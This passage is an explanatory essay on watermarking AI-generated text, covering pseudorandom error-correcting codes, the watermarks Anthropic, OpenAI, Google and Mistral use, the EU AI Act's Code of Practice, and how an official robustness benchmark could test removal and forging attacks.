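The theorem leaves room for watermarks that resist a limited amount of change, and cryptographers have since proved that several watermarks do. Many of these use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, built codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its tokens. If the code supplies those numbers, no efficient test can tell marked text from ordinary text, however many samples an attacker collects. This makes the mark much harder to learn from samples, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

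Christ and Gunn's watermark survives cropping and a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions, but their guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses which words to change. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) uses a broader error model that allows any insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a fixed fraction of the text's length. The language model must have enough freedom in its choice of words, and some of the results also require a vocabulary that grows with the level of security.

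A model can't follow the code when only one word fits, so even before an attack, the text may match the code only slightly better than chance. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) first constructs codes that survive a small fraction of edits. It explains that the usual way of turning codes into watermarks requires them to survive edits to almost half the symbols, and it combines its codes with another kind to reach that level. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) continues this work.

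Half is also the absolute limit for a code made of bits, because an attacker who replaces every bit with a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves no trace of the original. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that for an alphabet of q symbols, no scheme can reliably survive changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of them, and gives constructions that work at every lower rate. These fractions refer to symbols of the hidden code, so they don't translate directly into a share of the words a reader sees.

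*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) includes a definition with a more active opponent, who can request marked texts and query the detector. The detector must still find the mark in any text that contains a long enough passage close to one of the marked responses. The definition covers access that the text suites leave out, but it may not cover a thorough paraphrase, which can differ too much from the marked response.

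Cryptographic methods alone do not make a watermark robust. *Vaporizer* also tested a publicly detectable scheme that hides a digital signature in the text and uses error-correcting codes. Every attack, including one that only swapped neighbouring words, removed the mark from every text. The proofs for the newer schemes cover such edits up to a limit, but that limit is often an unspecified "sufficiently small" fraction. To compare one of these schemes with the fixed green list, a buyer would need to know how many edits the scheme is certain to survive in a 200-token text.

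## What should an official watermark benchmark require?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems generate, and to make the marks detectable. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' methods, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

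Regulators therefore need a way to measure robustness, but they have no official benchmark yet. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July that define robustness as accurate detection after both common alterations and adversarial attacks, but set no minimum rate. Companies can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary document by independent experts. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed its section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

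Under the Code, the European Commission's AI Office can endorse benchmarks after consulting member states and a taskforce of signatories. The Commission's page on the signatories describes two taskforces due to start in September but mentions no endorsed benchmark.

### The watermarks now in use

Anthropic marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, as it announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). It does so worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. The announcement gives no robustness figures, but Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it.

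Anthropic has since added the mark to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable for six of them if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are. A benchmark that used only the default settings would miss this weakness, which anyone who can change the settings can exploit without editing the text.

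OpenAI released its own method, textGrain, on 5 October. Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, explains it with a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely on average across all keys, and the model can still choose either one under any single key. A budget limits how much of this freedom the watermark uses.

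OpenAI planned to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks and let API customers choose whether to watermark theirs. On psychology texts, its detector found about 95% of watermarked 400-token passages and 80% of 200-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. In another test on 400-token texts, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter reduced it to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

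Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. On 2 December, Mistral published a watermark called Keyrings and a detector called TextOrca. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Mistral's figures look better than OpenAI's, but the companies tested different models and set different false-positive rates. If textGrain's scores roughly follow bell curves of equal width, tightening its false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower its detection rates from 92%, 66% and 17% to about 74%, 36% and 4%. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI has also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" methods such as SynthID-Text. Regulators can't check this claim without a common test.

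### What the Code requires companies to test

Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to make their marks robust to typical processing. For pictures, this includes compression, cropping, rotation, and printing and scanning, much like the attacks in StirMark. For text, the examples are swapped words, look-alike characters, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Including paraphrasing is a real improvement on short lists of small edits.

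However, the Code doesn't set the strength of any of these operations, so a company could cover them all and still choose mild versions. OpenAI's tests with a tenth and a quarter of the words replaced would both count as word swaps, yet one gives 66% and the other 17%. "Paraphrasing" could mean rewording one short stretch, as in Janas and colleagues' test, or having a capable model rewrite the whole text.

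The same measure separately requires companies to assess resistance to malicious behaviour, including attempts to copy, remove, regenerate or modify the mark. Each company chooses the attacks it considers plausible for its own content and watermark. This lets testers fit attacks to the watermark, which a fixed suite does not allow. But the company choosing the attacks is also the one that would suffer most from a bad result. Even an honest company may pick attacks its watermark resists, since those are the ones its engineers had in mind when they designed it.

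The wording about malicious behaviour is also weaker in places. The measure's opening sentence requires marks to keep working under both typical processing and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible. But the detailed instructions require companies to make their marks robust to typical processing, and only to assess resilience to deliberate attacks. The Code measures resistance to attackers by whether a company can tell that someone has tampered with a mark. This makes sense for forging, but if an attacker has removed the mark completely, there is nothing left to check. A benchmark should therefore measure removal and forging separately.

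Measure 3.2 requires companies to test reliability, where possible, on data they did not use in training or development. This reduces overfitting to particular texts, but the measure does not require testing against attacks the designers have not seen. A company could tune its watermark to one paraphraser and then report results for the same paraphraser on new texts.

Until the AI Office endorses a benchmark, Measure 4.2 lets companies use internal benchmarks and industry practice. Bringing in outside experts to attack the watermark is optional. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, argues that much will depend on how national regulators assess compliance. Those regulators can demand a company's documentation and access to its marking and detection systems. Companies must also correct well-supported failings that outsiders report, so a researcher who publishes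 a working attack can prompt a repair even if no benchmark includes that attack.

The benchmark also needs to test the text watermark alone. Under the Code, a company's marking techniques are judged together, and a Word file or PDF may carry signed metadata as well as a watermark. If a test edits the file but keeps the metadata, detection could be nearly perfect even when the watermark is weak. Anyone can remove the metadata by copying the text into a new document.

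An endorsed benchmark would also give companies a stronger reason to tune their designs to it, because its scores would help determine which marking methods they can use. Under Measure 1.1, a company that wants to use an alternative to the Code's marking techniques must show, using recognised benchmarks, that the alternative performs at least as well.

### Which remedies help with which fault?

| Remedy | Coverage gap | Overfitting | Position in the Code |
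|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks fitted to the watermark | yes | partly | company chooses the attacks |
| Undisclosed tests | only if the hidden attacks are strong | yes | unseen data, where possible |
| New versions of the suite | yes | until designers tune to them | encourages updates to the threat assessment |
| Open contests | yes | partly | optional |
| Independent testers | partly | partly | optional |
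| Stated attacker access | shows where the gap is | no | part of the company's choice of threats |
| Worst result beside the average | no, but stops easy tests hiding a failure | no | not specified |
| Forging tests | yes | no | company chooses the attacks |

Fitted attacks are the most important addition. Training them can take little compute, as it did for Diaa and colleagues' paraphrasers, but devising them takes skilled work. The results also depend on the attacker's skill, so if a better team attacks one of two equally strong watermarks, that watermark will look weaker.

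An official benchmark could reduce this problem by giving every watermark the same attack budget, for example two specialists for two weeks and 100 hours on a graphics processor. It could also run a publicly available trained paraphraser on every watermark as a minimum test, which costs little. The 103 signatories would not all need separate studies, because the Code lets a company rely on tests by the supplier of its model or watermark. The AI Office could therefore concentrate on the much smaller number of distinct methods.

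### Testing the access that the rules create

A benchmark should specify what the attacker knows and can access. This is the most useful fact about the attacker, and the phrase "robust to adversarial attack" leaves it out. Developers have published SynthID-Text's algorithm and plan to release textGrain's, so a test should assume that attackers know both. Attackers can also collect large numbers of marked texts by using the products. It is still uncertain how much access they will have to the detectors.

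Anthropic and OpenAI currently limit access to text detectors to approved users. The Code permits this for plain text, but only until more reliable methods become standard. Meanwhile, companies must give regulators, news organisations, researchers, schools and several other groups free access with no limit on requests, even though the Code also encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks.

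One careless or dishonest account holder among thousands could therefore be enough to enable an attack. With an unrestricted account, an attacker might within hours collect the 50,000 detector scores that Zhang and colleagues' guided attack needed. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark, so that attack would not work on it. But the BOWS contests showed that attackers can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers, at least when the watermarks are in pictures.

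In its guidelines, the Commission goes further and favours detectors that people can run on their own devices. With an ordinary keyed watermark, such a detector would put the secret key on every device, where an attacker might extract it. Designers could use methods with a public detector, but they would have to show that those marks also survive editing.

The benchmark should test each watermark with the access that its company offers, and again whenever that access changes. The next change is due by 2 February 2027, when signatories must have implemented a way for detectors from different companies to work together, for example by sending one query to several detectors.

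Combining results from several detectors will affect false positives as well as attacks. Suppose a teacher submits a human-written essay to ten independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that at least one wrongly flags the essay is 9.6%. If each detector's rate is 0.1%, the combined rate is about 1%. Companies that expect other services to combine their results should therefore report detection at a false-positive rate below 1%.

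Shared detection also changes what counts as removal. According to the Commission's guidelines, AI paraphrasing that substantially changes a text requires a mark, while AI translation generally does not. If someone rewrites Claude's text with another company's marked model, Claude's detector may find nothing, but the other company's detector may flag the rewrite. The benchmark should report both results, because the other company's result matters for whether AI produced the text, and Claude's matters for which company's model did. People could still avoid detection by using translation services that don't mark their output or by running unwatermarked models themselves.

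### Removal and forging need separate scores

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, concluded that no single method met all the legal requirements. Marks that survive heavy editing are open to forgery. Those that are hard to forge are easy to remove, such as signed metadata, which gives strong evidence of a file's origin but disappears when someone copies the text. Combining signed metadata with a watermark doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the metadata, change the text and leave the watermark in place.

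A benchmark should therefore include at least two forging tests. In one, the attacker changes a fact in a genuine marked text, and in the other, the attacker uses samples or detector results to try to put the mark on a new text. The benchmark should score these tests separately because detecting the mark in the first may not be an error. Anthropic states that a detected mark means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Under that interpretation, the detector is right to flag a Claude text in which someone has changed a date, but not a text that Claude never processed.

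Reporting both kinds of forgery makes it harder to pick a single winner. A company that switches between keys to prevent forgery may make its watermark easier to remove, as Pang and colleagues found. The AI Office would have to decide how much forgery to tolerate in return for better detection. Averaging the two scores would set that trade-off without requiring anyone to justify it.

### Which tests should remain secret?

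Publishing a test lets researchers check the results, find mistakes and compare new methods with old ones. Publication also allows outside analysis. In the same month that OpenAI released textGrain, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) examined whether OpenAI's proposed detector was the best possible one. But designers can tune their watermarks to a published test. If the test is secret, nobody outside can check it, and a mistake in it could damage a company that has no way to find the mistake.

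AUTOMARK's private grader hid its prompts and keys but not its attacks. An official benchmark could also hide some of its attacks. The AI Office would publish the kinds of attack, the range of strengths and the quality limit, but withhold the specific models, instructions and combinations. After a year it would publish the hidden attacks and replace them.

The AI Office could publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden test files at the start. Once the files became public, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the AI Office had not changed the tests. The signatories' taskforce could advise on the published part, since its members know how people use their products, but they should not see the hidden part.

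A new watermark may score lower on the hidden attacks because it was tuned to the published ones, or because the hidden attacks are harder. To tell which, the benchmark should also run both sets on a reference watermark that has a similar design but hasn't been changed since before the suite existed.

This comparison needs large samples. It uses four detection rates, and if each is near 70% and comes from 1,000 separate texts, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way:

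1.96 × √(4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.057

With 4,000 texts per rate, it falls to about 3 points. Running all the attacks on the same texts could reduce it further.

Regulators would find it hard to fine a company for failing a test that it could neither see nor dispute. The legal minimum should therefore rest on published tests, and regulators should investigate a large, unexplained drop in performance on hidden ones. They already have the right to request access to the systems, and confidentiality rules protect what companies show them.

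New versions make tuning less useful, but they make scores from different years hard to compare. If detection falls from 80% to 60%, the watermark may have become weaker or the attacks stronger. Testing the reference watermark on every version would help distinguish these causes. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, but the attacks need more frequent updates, as StirMark's did.

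Old watermarks also need to be tested against new attacks. Under the Code, a company that replaces its detector must still be able to recognise content it has already marked. But nobody can add a stronger watermark to copies already in circulation, so texts from 2026 will have only their current watermarks to withstand later attacks.

### Who should run the tests?

Independent testers have less reason than the company to choose mild attacks. They can also test several watermarks under the same conditions, as StirMark's evaluation service was meant to do. To test properly, they need the detector, texts marked with several keys, and unmarked texts from the same model.

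Such access creates a security risk, and companies may try to hire the most lenient laboratory. The AI Office could assign the laboratories itself and have them use test keys that the companies never use for customers. Independent testing also costs money, and about half of the organisations that had signed the Code by the end of July were small or new companies. It would therefore make sense for large suppliers to pay for testing the methods that smaller ones use.

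Open contests attract attackers whom a laboratory wouldn't think to hire. They suit detector-query attacks especially well because the organisers can control the number of queries. But one entrant can change the outcome, as the BOWS results showed. Separate prizes for each watermark would spread the effort more evenly, but wouldn't guarantee that equally good attackers tried each one. A contest is therefore a good way to find new attacks for the suite, but a poor way to rank watermarks. The organisers should tell affected companies about successful attacks before publishing them, since watermarks already in use may have the same weakness.

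### Reporting the results

A benchmark should report the worst result beside the average. OpenAI's three detection rates, for unaltered text and two levels of word swapping, average 58%, but the lowest is 17%. A benchmark should also report the share of texts that stay detectable whichever attack in the suite is used, because an attacker with access to the detector can try them all and keep one that works.

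A watermark's worst score across attacks can understate its true detection rate when the samples are small. Suppose a watermark has a true detection rate of 70% after each of 12 attacks. With 1,000 texts per attack, the lowest of the 12 measured rates will average about 67.6%. With 100 texts, it will average about 62.5%. Testers can correct for this by finding the worst attack on one set of texts and measuring it again on another. They should also exclude attacks that spoil the text, and have people check a sample of the rewrites.

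Requiring every watermark to reach a single minimum score under the worst attack would probably not work. The law requires only what is technically feasible, and no current text watermark is known to withstand a thorough paraphrase tailored to it. A more realistic rule would set thresholds for surviving ordinary processing, for false positives and for forgery, and require companies to disclose how well their watermarks resist removal by stronger attackers.

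The report for each watermark could fit on one page. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | watermark 3.1 alone, without metadata; default and extreme temperature settings |
| Meaning of a positive result | this company's model wrote or edited part of the text |
| Sample | 4,000 marked and 50,000 unmarked texts; four languages; 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens; five keys |
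| False positives | 0.1% on average; 0.3% for the worst key |
| Detection on unaltered text | 88% |
| Published attacks | average 71%; worst 34%; 22% of texts survived all of them |
| Quality | people accepted 85% of 200 sampled rewrites |
| Fitted attack | 9% detected; attackers had the algorithm, 10,000 marked texts and two weeks, but no detector |
| Attack with detector access | 3% detected after 2,000 yes-or-no queries per text |
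| Forging | 93% accepted after one changed fact; 12% of newly written forgeries accepted |
| Hidden attacks | 6 points below published ones; reference watermark 4 points below |
| Tuning | designers tried 30 variants on the published suite |
| Tester and expiry | independent laboratory; suite version 2027-1; valid for one year |

The benchmark should also report the rates separately for each text length and language, because a good result on 1,000-token English texts could hide a poor one on 200-token texts in another language. The Code requires watermarks on plain text longer than 200 tokens, so the shorter texts in this example are close to the legal minimum.

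The tuning entry relies on the company's honesty. Companies could keep a dated log of every variant they ran on the published suite, and regulators could ask for it with the rest of the documentation. Even from an accurate log, regulators could not tell whether trying the 30 variants had made the watermark stronger in general or only better at the published suite. In the example, the watermark loses two points more than the reference on the hidden attacks, which is within the margin of error for 4,000 texts.
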